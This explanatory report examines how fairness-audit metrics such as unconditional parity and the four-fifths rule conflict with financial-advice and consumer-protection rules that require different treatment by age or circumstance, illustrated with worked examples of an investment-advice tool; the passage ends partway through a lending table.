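# Fairness Metrics and Legally Required Differences in Treatment by Age or Circumstance

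## What is the conflict between fairness audits and rules that require different treatment?

A fairness audit checks whether an automated system treats groups of people differently, such as men and women or the young and the old. Many of the standard checks come from hiring and lending, where a gap between groups is a reasonable warning sign. In financial advice, however, rules require an adviser, human or automated, to fit the recommendation to the client, and clients of different ages often need different things. An auditor can therefore see a gap as a fault when a financial regulator would see it as compliance.

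Suppose an advice tool has two clients, one who is 35 and saving for retirement, and one who is 70 and needs the money in three years. The tool steers the younger client towards shares and the older one towards cash, because shares tend to earn more over long periods but can fall badly in any given year. If they fall, the 35-year-old has three decades to make up the loss, but the 70-year-old might have to sell while prices are low.

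An auditor runs the tool on thousands of clients and finds a large gap between age groups in how often it recommends buying shares. The tool therefore fails unconditional parity, which requires equal rates across groups with no adjustment for anything else. The developer could fix that by pushing everyone towards the same middling mix. The new tool would pass the audit but break the suitability rule, which requires a recommendation to fit the individual client's circumstances and aims. It would probably be unsuitable for both clients, since one would hold too much in shares and the other too little.

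### Who runs a fairness audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and post it publicly, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. In December 2025, the State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

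In European finance, the firms that build and use AI systems have the first responsibility for checking them for bias. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) describes their duties. It is a discussion paper by three staff members of the ACPR, France's supervisor of banks and insurers, and does not bind the ACPR. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. In finance, the high-risk class covers only two uses, judging the creditworthiness of individuals and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance.

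A fairness audit of an investment-advice tool is likely to come from the firm's own policy, a financial supervisor or outside researchers. Financial authorities have encouraged such audits. In a non-binding 2025 opinion, EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, recommended that insurers monitor their AI systems with fairness metrics. Singapore's central bank and its industry partners have built Veritas, an open-source toolkit that automates some of the calculations. Such software can compute a gap between groups, but a person still has to decide whether the gap is wrong.

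### Disparity, bias and discrimination

Chhun and colleagues separate three things that people tend to run together.

A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, outputs or performance. A lending model that uses income will, by design, give different scores to groups with different incomes, which does not by itself show that anything is wrong. A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard. A model that makes more mistakes about one group than another is biased relative to a standard of accuracy, and a chatbot that understands some customers less well is biased relative to a standard of service. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm, the rights at stake and the law. For example, pricing car insurance by the driver's height would in effect charge by sex, because men are generally taller, and EU guidelines prohibit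 it.

The advice tool's gap is a disparity, but whether it is a bias depends on the standard. The original tool is biased if the standard is equal rates. If recommendations are instead judged by how well they fit each client's time horizon (how long until the client needs the money), the original tool is fine and the "corrected" one is biased, because it gives bad advice to whole age groups in a predictable direction. An auditor who counts every gap as a fault has already chosen equal rates as the standard, often without writing the choice down.

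Statistically accurate pricing can still be unlawful. Women have fewer car accidents than men on average, so an insurer that charged them less was using a sound statistic. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the practice in 2011, in *Test-Achats*, and insurers had to drop sex-based pricing from December 2012. Those prices showed no bias when judged by accuracy, which is why Chhun and colleagues say that supervisors have to use a legal standard.

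### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as age, sex, race or disability, on which the law restricts different treatment. Direct discrimination is lawful only under a short list of exceptions. The nearest American concept is disparate treatment, but Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that disparate treatment requires an intent to discriminate and direct discrimination does not.

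Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the decision-maker cannot show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that rejects every applicant under 1.70 metres, a rule that excludes most women without mentioning sex. The American term for indirect discrimination is disparate impact.

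The advice tool could fall under either heading, depending on how its developer built it. If it reduces the allocation to shares based on the client's date of birth, it uses age directly. If it only asks "when will you need this money?", it uses a neutral question that happens to sort people by age, and the firm has an obvious justification because the advice depends on the answer. The two versions might give most clients the same recommendation, so an auditor who looks only at the outputs could not tell them apart.

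In the United States, the scope for disparate-impact claims has narrowed sharply in 2026, at least for credit. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under employment and housing statutes, but it has never ruled on whether they are allowed under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under that act, had long allowed for them. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, states that the act does not authorize them. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

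The change may not last. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued to undo it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the suit on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. For now, a gap that would once have led to a federal case against a lender carries much less legal weight in the United States than a similar gap might in Europe.

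### When equal treatment is the violation

A principle usually credited to Aristotle underlies this conflict: treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently. Parity audits apply only the first half. The principle also has no content until someone specifies which similarities count, a point Weerts and colleagues take from the legal scholar Peter Westen.

Human rights law can require that people in different circumstances be treated differently. In 1983 a Greek army tribunal convicted Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, of insubordination for refusing to wear the military uniform. He spent two years and a day in prison. In 1988 he sat a public examination for twelve posts as a chartered accountant and came second out of sixty candidates. The profession's board rejected him because the law barred anyone convicted of a serious crime, and his offence counted as one.

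Greece argued that the rule was neutral because it applied to everyone with such a conviction, including Orthodox and Catholic Christians, and officials had no power to consider anyone's motives. This is hard to fault as a parity argument, because everyone in the category got the same result.

In *Case of Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Greece for excluding a man from accountancy because he had been convicted of refusing to wear a military uniform on religious grounds. Under the court's existing case law, a state discriminates when it treats people in analogous situations differently without an objective and reasonable justification. The court added that a state also discriminates when, without such a justification, it fails "to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different". The ban was meant to keep dishonest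 people out of accountancy, but Thlimmenos's refusal implied no dishonesty. He had already served his sentence, so excluding him only punished him further. The court faulted the legislature for not including suitable exceptions to the ban.

Minority Rights Group's *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000) describes the case as pivotal for the recognition of indirect discrimination in the court's case law. Applying the judgment directly to an advice tool would be a stretch, because it binds states, and the Convention's ban on discrimination applies only where the facts touch another Convention right, in this case freedom of religion. The difference between people also has to be significant, and a state can still justify ignoring it. But the reasoning is useful in other settings. A uniform rule is a choice, and the person who made it may have to justify it by the rule's purpose. A savings tool that ignores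 when its clients need their money would be hard to justify that way.

### Required, permitted and forbidden differences

For an auditor the useful question about any difference in treatment is whether the law requires it, permits it or forbids it.

Removing a difference in treatment that the rules require is a breach. Recommending cash to the 70-year-old with a three-year horizon is a required difference, and so was the exception that Greece failed to make. EU consumer-credit rules also create required differences. A lender has to assess each applicant's income, expenditure and financial situation, so groups with different finances will usually end up with different approval rates.

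When the law permits a difference in treatment but doesn't require it, the firm can choose whether to apply it. Chhun and colleagues cite the European Commission's guidance that car insurers may set prices by engine size, even though men tend to drive cars with more powerful engines. Since insurers don't have to do this, an auditor can fairly ask one that does for its reasons, and whether a smaller difference in price would have served the same purpose.

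The EU forbids insurers from basing premiums on sex or body height, but allows them to use engine size. Height and engine size both correlate with sex, and both would help predict accidents. Height would do so only because men are taller and have more accidents, whereas a powerful engine has its own connection with risk. A simple correlation can't distinguish between these two cases.

The class also depends on the decision, the place and the date. Sex-based insurance premiums were lawful in much of Europe until December 2012. Two sets of rules can also conflict within one decision. Chhun and colleagues observe that EU lending rules mainly address the danger of loans that borrowers may be unable to repay, while the AI Act focuses more on creditworthy people being denied loans. A low approval rate for some group might count as protection under the lending rules and as exclusion under the AI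 Act.

A single measured gap can contain all three kinds of difference. Suppose the advice tool recommends shares to far fewer 70-year-olds than 35-year-olds. Most of the gap may come from shorter investment horizons, which the suitability rule requires the tool to take into account. Some may come from a cautious house policy on retirement income that the firm could defend but was not required to adopt. The rest may come from a pattern in old sales data, where advisers assumed that elderly clients would not understand shares. That pattern would affect a 70-year-old investing for a grandchild's thirtieth birthday, decades away, and the suitability rule does not justify it.

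### Why age is unlike race or sex

Much of the research on fair machine learning treats protected characteristics as interchangeable and applies the same formula to each. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that anyone who applies a method developed for one trait to another should explicitly justify doing so. One of Wang's examples is a popular discrimination test for language models that varies a person's age, race and gender across scenarios as different as approving a loan, approving an adoption and going on a date. Few people would think it wrong to consider age or gender when choosing whom to date. The same test compares people over 60 with people under 60, although the main US statute on age discrimination in employment protects people aged 40 and over.

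Age bears directly on the facts that financial advice depends on. An adviser who knows that a client is 35 has a fair idea of when the client will retire, which the client's race or sex would not reveal. Chhun and colleagues explain that protected traits often correlate with financial risk because of unequal access to education, jobs and credit, so a model that exploits the correlation treats past disadvantage as a neutral signal. They include age in that warning, and some of it applies, for instance where older workers struggle to get hired. But the link between age and years to retirement comes mostly from arithmetic rather than past disadvantage.

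Everyone also ages at a predictable pace, as Wang notes. A rule that gives shares to the young and cash to those about to spend their savings can treat each person both ways over a lifetime, and nobody is worse off for having been born into one group. There is no comparable argument for a rule that sorts people by race.

Some laws treat age differently from race or sex. Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 lets a person defend even direct age discrimination by showing that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The act has no such general defence for direct discrimination by race or sex. EU directives on access to goods and services protect only racial or ethnic origin and sex, according to Weerts and colleagues, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does list age. EU data-protection law doesn't place the special restrictions on age that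 it places on ethnic origin or health, so a firm faces fewer obstacles to holding the data it needs to audit by age.

None of this lets a firm treat people differently by age whenever it wants. US credit law prohibits age discrimination against applicants old enough to make a contract. According to the University of Cambridge's *Age*, a guidance page on the British rules, an employer might be able to justify a compulsory retirement age, but barring applicants over 40 from a medical degree probably cannot be justified. The lifetime argument is also limited, because it works only if the rule lasts long enough for each person to spend time in the favored age group while it applies. Someone who is 70 when a lender introduces a new scoring system was never scored by it at 35.

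## Which advice and consumer-protection rules require different treatment by age or circumstance?

Few financial rules require a firm to treat a 70-year-old differently from a 35-year-old. The rules on advice require a firm to learn about each client and recommend something suitable, which leads to differences between age groups because their circumstances differ. Some rules that mention age only permit firms to use it. Regulation is therefore a good explanation for only some age gaps, and an auditor needs to know which rule the firm is relying on.

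### Advice that has to fit the client

The American wording is the most explicit about age. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit body that regulates brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its rule *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer's "investment profile". The profile starts with the customer's age and also covers time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need cash), risk tolerance, tax status, finances, goals and experience. FINRA added age and time horizon to the explicit list when it wrote the current rule, which took effect in 2012.

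Rule 2111 no longer covers most brokers' advice to ordinary savers, though, because it excludes any recommendation that falls under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. That regulation covers recommendations to people who invest mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The customer profile in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest* contains the same items, including age and time horizon. An auditor who checks a retail product against Rule 2111 is probably using the wrong text, although this makes little practical difference for the customer profile.

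Under the regulation's "care obligation", a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation could be in the best interest of "at least some retail customers". The broker also needs a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the best interest of the particular customer who receives it, based on that customer's profile. Recommending the same moderate-risk portfolio to every client would pass the first test, because it suits some customers, but would probably fail the second for a 70-year-old who needs the money in three years.

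Regulation Best Interest allows a broker to give two clients the same recommendation. Cash may suit both the 70-year-old and a 35-year-old who needs the money for a house deposit in three years. A broker breaches the regulation by recommending something without a good reason to think it fits the client. Retail customers cannot waive the regulation's protections, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, so a firm cannot avoid this duty by getting clients to sign it away.

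Another way to satisfy an auditor would be to delete age from the tool's inputs. But Rule 2111, where it still applies, requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to obtain and analyse every listed item, including age, unless it has a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", to believe that an item is irrelevant in the particular case. A developer might have a decent argument for some clients, since age may add little once the tool's inputs show that a client needs the money in three years. But the exception depends on the facts of each case, so it is hard to see how it could cover ignoring age for everyone.

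Regulation Best Interest contains no such documentation rule, but the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the care obligations advises firms that leave out a usual item to consider recording why. The bulletin also covers investment advisers, who owe clients a fiduciary duty under a separate statute and run many of the automated advice services. SEC staff think the two standards "generally yield substantially similar results".

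Several of the bulletin's answers concern circumstances that tend to come with age. If a firm has reason to know that a client has retired, its information about the client may no longer be sufficient, and it may have to update the client's profile before advising again. For a client with a high need for liquidity, the adviser should consider excluding long-term investments that are hard to sell. If a firm can't get enough information about a client, the staff think it should generally decline to advise. A firm would go against that advice if it used a tool that filled in a client's missing time horizon with the average for other clients.

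Some tools fall outside Rule 2111, the suitability rule. For example, a firm can publish a general model on its website with more shares for the young and more bonds for the old, as long as it names no particular security, bases the model on generally accepted investment theory and discloses the important assumptions. Rule 2111 doesn't require these age differences, so the firm has to defend them on other grounds.

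European law reaches a similar result without mentioning age in the main text. MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, requires a firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio to obtain "the necessary information" about the client so that it can recommend suitable investments. ESMA's *Article 25*, the European Securities and Markets Authority's online copy of the provision, lists this information as the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance).

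ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) give age as an example of a fact that may matter, mostly because it helps a firm judge how much risk a client is willing to take and how long the client will hold an investment. They list being close to retirement separately, under employment, because it may change the client's finances or goals. Other examples include a new child, a child old enough to start university, and a planned house purchase.

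The guidelines carry less weight than the directive. National regulators and firms must "make every effort to comply", and a regulator that chooses not to comply must give ESMA its reasons. Under the guidelines, which cover automated advice, firms should assess client information consistently however they collect it. This requires equal treatment only in the method, so a firm can apply the same careful process to every client and still recommend very different portfolios.

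A European firm might comply without asking for a date of birth if its other questions are good enough, but compliance would be much harder if it never found out when clients will need their money.

The EU is loosening part of this test. On 17 December 2025 the Council and Parliament reached a political agreement on a package that will revise MiFID II (Elvinger Hoss Prussen, *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy*). Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026) reports that advisers who recommend diversified, simple and cheap products will no longer have to assess the client's investment knowledge. That would not remove the main reason for age gaps, which is how soon clients need their money.

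### Age built into the product

Many American workers never choose how to invest their workplace pension, so the plan's managers have to choose for them and could be sued if the investment loses money. A Labor Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2550.404c–5* (2010), protects the managers from liability for these losses if they use a "qualified default investment alternative", notify workers in advance and let them move their money at least once every three months. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to the contents page of the Code's *Rules and Regulations for Fiduciary Responsibility*.

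One qualifying default is a fund with a mix of shares and bonds "based on the participant's age, target retirement date" or life expectancy. The fund must be designed to become more conservative as the worker gets older. The usual example is a target-date fund, which might hold mostly shares for a 30-year-old and move steadily into bonds as retirement approaches. A plan can also use a managed account, in which a professional adjusts each worker's investments on the same basis.

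Advice rules treat age as one fact among many, but the rule for default funds lets them use age and ignore almost everything else, expressly including a worker's risk tolerance and other investments. Two 60-year-olds, one with a large fortune and one with no other savings, can therefore get the same mix of investments. This is crude, but plan administrators know workers' ages and may know little else about those who never chose their investments.

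The rule doesn't require a plan to use age. A plan can choose a balanced fund that ignores age and has a single level of risk "appropriate for participants of the plan as a whole". Workers aged 25 and 64 would then hold the same mix of investments, and the plan's managers would get the same protection as they would with an age-based fund. An employer who cites this rule to explain differences by age in its default funds is therefore describing a choice the rule permits.

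The rule discourages putting everyone in cash. A fund designed to preserve the value of savings generally qualifies for only 120 days after a worker's first contribution. In the preamble to the rule, *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007), the Department of Labor accepted that such investments "may be prudent for some participants". But a plan that left every worker in a money market fund for decades would lose the rule's protection and have to defend the decision on its merits. Even with a qualifying default, a plan's managers remain responsible for selecting the fund prudently and monitoring it.

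The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), published in March, proposes a new safe harbour for choosing plan investments. Those who follow its steps would be protected from liability. According to Goodwin's *The Proposal and Safe Harbor* (2026), it would cover any type of investment on a plan's menu and go into a separate section of the code. The age-based default would apparently stay as it is.

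### Fixed age thresholds

Some rules apply from a set age. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a brokerage firm delay a withdrawal or a trade when it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer, such as a relative draining the account. The rule covers everyone aged 65 and over, as well as younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment.

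FINRA's definition covers a 66-year-old fund manager with no sign of impairment but not a gullible 60-year-old. *Regulatory Notice 17-11* explains that the definition is meant to cover investors who are "particularly susceptible to financial exploitation", and a threshold of 65 is easy to apply. But age alone never justifies a hold, because the firm must also reasonably believe that exploitation has happened or will be attempted.

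A firm that places a hold must start an internal review immediately and notify the people authorised to trade on the account within two business days, unless it suspects them or cannot reach them. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can extend it by 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion, and by another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, agency or court. The maximum is 55 business days.

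Under Rule 2165, a firm "may" place a hold but, according to the notes to the rule, doesn't have to, so a firm that never used holds would not breach it. FINRA later said it wrote the rule because some firms worried that its existing rules did not explicitly allow them to delay a suspicious withdrawal. The rule does not protect firms that place holds on unimpaired customers under 65, so a firm that placed the same holds on customers of every age would face more risk than one that placed none.

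Suppose an auditor finds that a firm freezes far more withdrawals by 70-year-olds than by 50-year-olds. Part of the gap follows from the age threshold in Rule 2165, and part may reflect more attempts to exploit older people. Another part could come from staff who treat the same unusual withdrawal as suspicious at 70 and normal at 50. The rule does not justify that part, because it requires a reasonable belief of exploitation in each case.

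In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve longer holds for older and impaired customers, up to 145 business days, when authorities need more time to investigate. It also proposed a delay of up to 10 business days for suspected fraud against customers of any age. Younger customers would get some of the protection that only older ones have now, but the difference in the maximum delay would grow from 55 business days to 135.

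A hold can also harm the customer, who may need the money. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, Chris Iacovella, who heads the industry group ASA, objected to rules that would subject innocent customers to "months-long freezes, account holds, or intrusive data collection". An older customer whose account is frozen by mistake is treated worse because of a rule designed to help older customers.

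Japan's safeguards start later in life and apply to the sale itself. The Japan Securities Dealers Association, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires its members to adopt internal rules on selling to older customers. Its guidelines suggest extra care from about 75 and stricter steps from about 80. For riskier products, staff need a manager's approval before approaching an older customer, and a customer over 80 normally has to wait until at least the next day to place the order. A broker that used the same procedure to sell complex bonds to customers of all ages would therefore break the association's rules.

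Singapore applies special safeguards to sales of investments and life insurance to clients who meet two of three criteria: being 62 or older, not being proficient in English, and lacking secondary-school qualifications. The safeguards include the chance to bring someone they trust to the meeting. Age alone is not enough, so a 70-year-old retired banker who speaks fluent English does not qualify. The test is therefore less crude than an age cutoff alone, but it can still miss a well-educated client whose memory is failing.

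Chhun and colleagues describe many European customer-protection rules as "protection through abstention", because the rules protect people by keeping firms from selling or lending to them. This also describes much of what happens at these age thresholds, where the firm waits, asks more questions or declines to sell. An audit that counts only completed sales will record this as older people getting less.

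### Duties that depend on circumstances

British regulation relies more on a customer's circumstances than on age. Since July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has applied the Consumer Duty. Its central principle is that a firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and must help customers pursue their financial objectives, which includes taking account of vulnerable customers. They must also monitor whether some groups get worse outcomes than others.

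In its 2021 guidance, FG21/1, the FCA describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose health, life events, resilience or capability makes them more open to harm. Resilience means the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock, and capability includes literacy and confidence with money. Old age is not one of the four factors, so a healthy 80-year-old with ample savings may not be vulnerable. A 30-year-old whose partner has just died may be vulnerable for some months and then recover.

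A firm needs to understand what its customers need, train staff to notice signs of difficulty, and design products and communications with those needs in mind. It can't comply by permanently labelling everyone over a certain age as vulnerable, because vulnerability can come and go. The guidance doesn't bind firms as the Duty does, and it lets them decide what help is appropriate. Still, a firm would find it hard to claim that it had acted to deliver a good outcome if it put every caller through the same automated menu, including a caller who had already disclosed dementia.

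The Equality Act 2010 is stricter when the customer is disabled. If a firm's usual way of working puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the firm must take reasonable steps to avoid it. For example, it might send statements in Braille, or let a deaf customer confirm a transaction in writing when everyone else has to telephone. It cannot charge the customer for the adjustment, and it should plan for common needs before a disabled customer complains.

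A bank that requires telephone confirmation from every customer treats them all alike, but the act classes its refusal to offer a disabled customer a reasonable alternative as discrimination. The reasoning resembles the Strasbourg court's in the case of Thlimmenos, the Greek accountant, but the duty here applies to private firms and specifies what they must do. The act also provides that treating disabled people more favourably is not disability discrimination against people who are not disabled.

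Firms only have to make adjustments for disabled customers that are reasonable, taking cost and practicality into account. A small advice firm, for example, does not have to rebuild its software for a single client. An auditor therefore cannot assume that every difference in favour of disabled customers was legally required, though firms are generally free to do more than the minimum.

In April 2026 the FCA opened a regime called targeted support, which falls between general information and full personal advice. A firm defines a group of people who share certain characteristics and gives everyone in the group the same ready-made suggestion. It might suggest that people in their forties who are saving very little increase their pension contributions, or that people with a lot of cash and no debts invest some of their money. Firms can choose whether to offer the service, but they need the FCA's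 permission to do so.

Targeted support is hard to audit for fairness because it works by sorting people into groups. Suggestions differ between groups by design, and everyone in a group gets the same suggestion even if full advice would have given them different recommendations. Firms have no duty to offer targeted support, but a firm that gave all its customers the same suggestion and called it targeted support would need good reason to think the suggestion suited all of them.

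### Firms that failed to adapt

In March 2024 the FCA published a review of the advice firms give clients on taking an income in retirement. These clients are spending their savings, so a large fall in the market early in retirement can do lasting damage. The FCA found that some advisers used standard assumptions about how much a client could safely withdraw and did not consider the client's circumstances. Some had not gathered basic information, such as what the client spent, or had not properly assessed how large a loss the client could bear.

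The review also found good practice, and as a supervisory exercise it did not establish that any particular firm broke the law. But the faults it found were failures to differentiate between clients. A withdrawal rate that is cautious for a client with a generous state and company pension may be reckless for someone who depends on the withdrawals for food and heating.

An American case shows the same failure in the choice of product. In June 2022 the SEC filed its first lawsuit under Regulation Best Interest, against the brokerage Western International Securities and five of its brokers. The SEC alleged that they had recommended risky, unrated corporate bonds to retirees and other retail customers, although the issuer had described the bonds as suitable only for people with substantial resources and no need for quick access to their money. It also alleged that the brokers did not understand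 the bonds well enough and had no reasonable basis to think the bonds suited these customers. Selling the bonds at the same rate to every age group would not have been a defense to either allegation.

| Rule | Who does what | Is a difference required? | What uniform treatment could breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest and FINRA Rule 2111 (US) | Brokers fit recommendations to a profile that includes age and time horizon | Yes, where the client's circumstances call for it | The duty to have a reasonable basis for each client |
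| MiFID II, Article 25(2) (EU) | Advisers and portfolio managers obtain the necessary facts and recommend what is suitable | Yes, where the client's circumstances call for it | The suitability duty |
| Default-pension rule (US) | Plan managers may use an age-based fund | No | Nothing, if all workers get a qualifying balanced fund; long-term cash for all loses the protection |
| FINRA Rule 2165 (US) | Brokers may delay suspicious transactions for customers aged 65 and over or with an impairment | No | Nothing, if the firm places no holds; other customers' holds lack protection |
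| Older-client sales rules (Japan) | Brokers adopt extra checks, with suggested ages of 75 and 80 | Yes | The brokers' association's rules |
| Special sales safeguards (Singapore) | Advisers give extra protection to clients who meet two of three criteria, one of them age | Yes, for those clients | The sales safeguards |
| Consumer Duty (UK) | Financial firms act to deliver good outcomes, including for vulnerable customers | Yes, where needs differ enough to affect the outcome | The Duty |
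| Equality Act adjustments (UK) | Service providers remove substantial disadvantages for disabled people | Yes, if the step is reasonable | The ban on disability discrimination |
| Targeted support (UK) | Authorised firms may give suggestions to groups with shared characteristics | No duty to offer it | The regime's standards, if the suggestion does not suit the group |

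## How does a simple parity test judge a system that follows these rules?

Suppose a firm builds an advice tool that ignores age and bases its advice partly on when each client will need the money. It offers a growth portfolio, made up mostly of shares, to 80% of clients with a long time horizon and 10% of clients with a short one. Time horizon doesn't decide every case because some people with decades ahead of them can't tolerate losses, and some who need this money soon have plenty more elsewhere.

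The firm has 1,000 clients under 50, of whom 800 have a long horizon, and 1,000 clients aged 65 or over, of whom 300 have one. The tool offers growth portfolios to 66% of the younger clients (640 with a long horizon and 20 with a short one) and 31% of the older clients (240 with a long horizon and 70 with a short one).

Unconditional parity, also called demographic parity or independence, requires these two rates to be equal. P(D = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every group a, where D = 1 means that the tool offers a growth portfolio, A is the client's age group and the vertical bar means "given". The formula has no term for time horizon, so the reason for the gap can't affect the result. With 1,000 clients in each group, a gap of 35 percentage points could not plausibly be due to chance.

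Auditors rarely insist on exactly equal rates. The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule, under which they flag a tool if the lower rate divided by the higher one is below 0.8. This tool's ratio is 31/66, or 0.47, so it fails by a wide margin.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The four-fifths rule comes from American hiring. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, many employers kept using tests that screened out more black applicants than white ones, and federal agencies issued differing guidance on whether they could. In 1978 four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the EEOC's text (1978), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". An employer whose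 test has an adverse impact must justify the test, usually by showing that it measures something relevant to the job.

The agencies themselves called the ratio a "rule of thumb", as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, and courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test for discrimination. One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.67, and so does a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men. The guidelines allow for this by letting agencies disregard a large gap based on small numbers and act on a smaller gap that is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

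The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the process is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the test with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points.

The more basic problem for an auditor of financial advice is that the guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age. They expressly do not apply to an employer's duties under the main federal statute on age discrimination. Applying the four-fifths rule to an age gap in investment advice therefore extends it beyond hiring and to a characteristic that the guidelines exclude even in hiring. Chhun and colleagues, staff at the French supervisor, find no robust scientific basis for an 80% threshold in any setting. They also conclude that French and EU law does not appear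 to require unconditional parity anywhere in finance.

The rule is also losing its official standing in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. In July the federal government's personnel agency, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. That month, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027, though other agencies could still apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old guidance on unintended discrimination in hiring had gone to the White House for review.

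Rescission would not necessarily stop auditors from using the ratio. Raghavan and Kim found that software vendors and fairness toolkits had adopted it for lending, housing and criminal justice, although it was written for hiring tests.

### What it would take to pass

Suppose the firm wants its advice tool to pass without changing which portfolios younger clients get. Four-fifths of 66% is 52.8%, so the firm must give growth portfolios to 528 older clients, up from 310. Only 300 older clients have a long horizon. Even if all 300 get growth portfolios, including the 60 whom the tool had passed over for other reasons, at least 228 older clients who need their money soon must get them too, up from 70 under the original tool.

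If the firm leaves those 60 clients alone, the number rises to 288, or 41% of the older clients with a short horizon. Younger clients with a short horizon still have a 10% chance of getting a growth portfolio. The original tool treated clients with the same horizon alike, whatever their age. To pass a test for age bias, the firm has started to discriminate by age, because the corrected tool is four times as likely to give a growth portfolio to an older client with a short horizon as to a younger one.

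The firm could instead take growth portfolios away from younger clients. If the older rate stays at 31%, the younger rate cannot exceed 38.75%, so at least 273 younger clients would lose their growth portfolios. Only 20 of the younger clients with growth portfolios had a short horizon, so at least 253 of those who lose them have decades to invest.

A developer might do this kind of damage without seeing these numbers. Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in which a firm tests its model, removes the data that contribute to the gap, rebuilds the model and repeats the process until it passes. Here the firm would remove time horizon. Suppose the tool then offered growth portfolios at the old overall rate of 48.5%, regardless of age or horizon. The ratio would be exactly 1, but about 340 of the 700 older clients with a short horizon would hold mostly shares. The firm would also have deleted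 one of the main facts it is expected to find out under advice rules.

The ratio is also harder to apply here than in hiring, where almost every applicant wants the job, because a growth portfolio is good for some clients and bad for others. If the auditor treats the cautious portfolio as the favourable outcome, the same 2,000 recommendations give rates of 34% for the younger clients and 69% for the older ones. The ratio is then 0.49, and the tool fails again, but this time the younger clients are the disadvantaged group.

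### Tests that count mistakes

Two other families of tests compare decisions with the correct answer. In lending, let D = 1 mean that the lender approves the loan and Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay it.

Error-rate parity, or separation, requires the chance of approval, P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a), to be the same for every group a, both among applicants who would repay (y = 1) and among those who would not (y = 0).

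Predictive parity, or sufficiency, requires P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = a) to be the same for every group a, both for approvals (d = 1) and for refusals (d = 0). Approved borrowers then repay at the same rate in every group.

Chhun and colleagues illustrate all three families with an invented lender that has 100 applicants in each of two groups. 80 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 50 in group B. The table shows what happens when the lender equalises each measure in turn.

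| What the lender equalises | Group | Applicants approved | Creditworthy applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Approved applicants who repay | Refused applicants who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | A | 60% | 75% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
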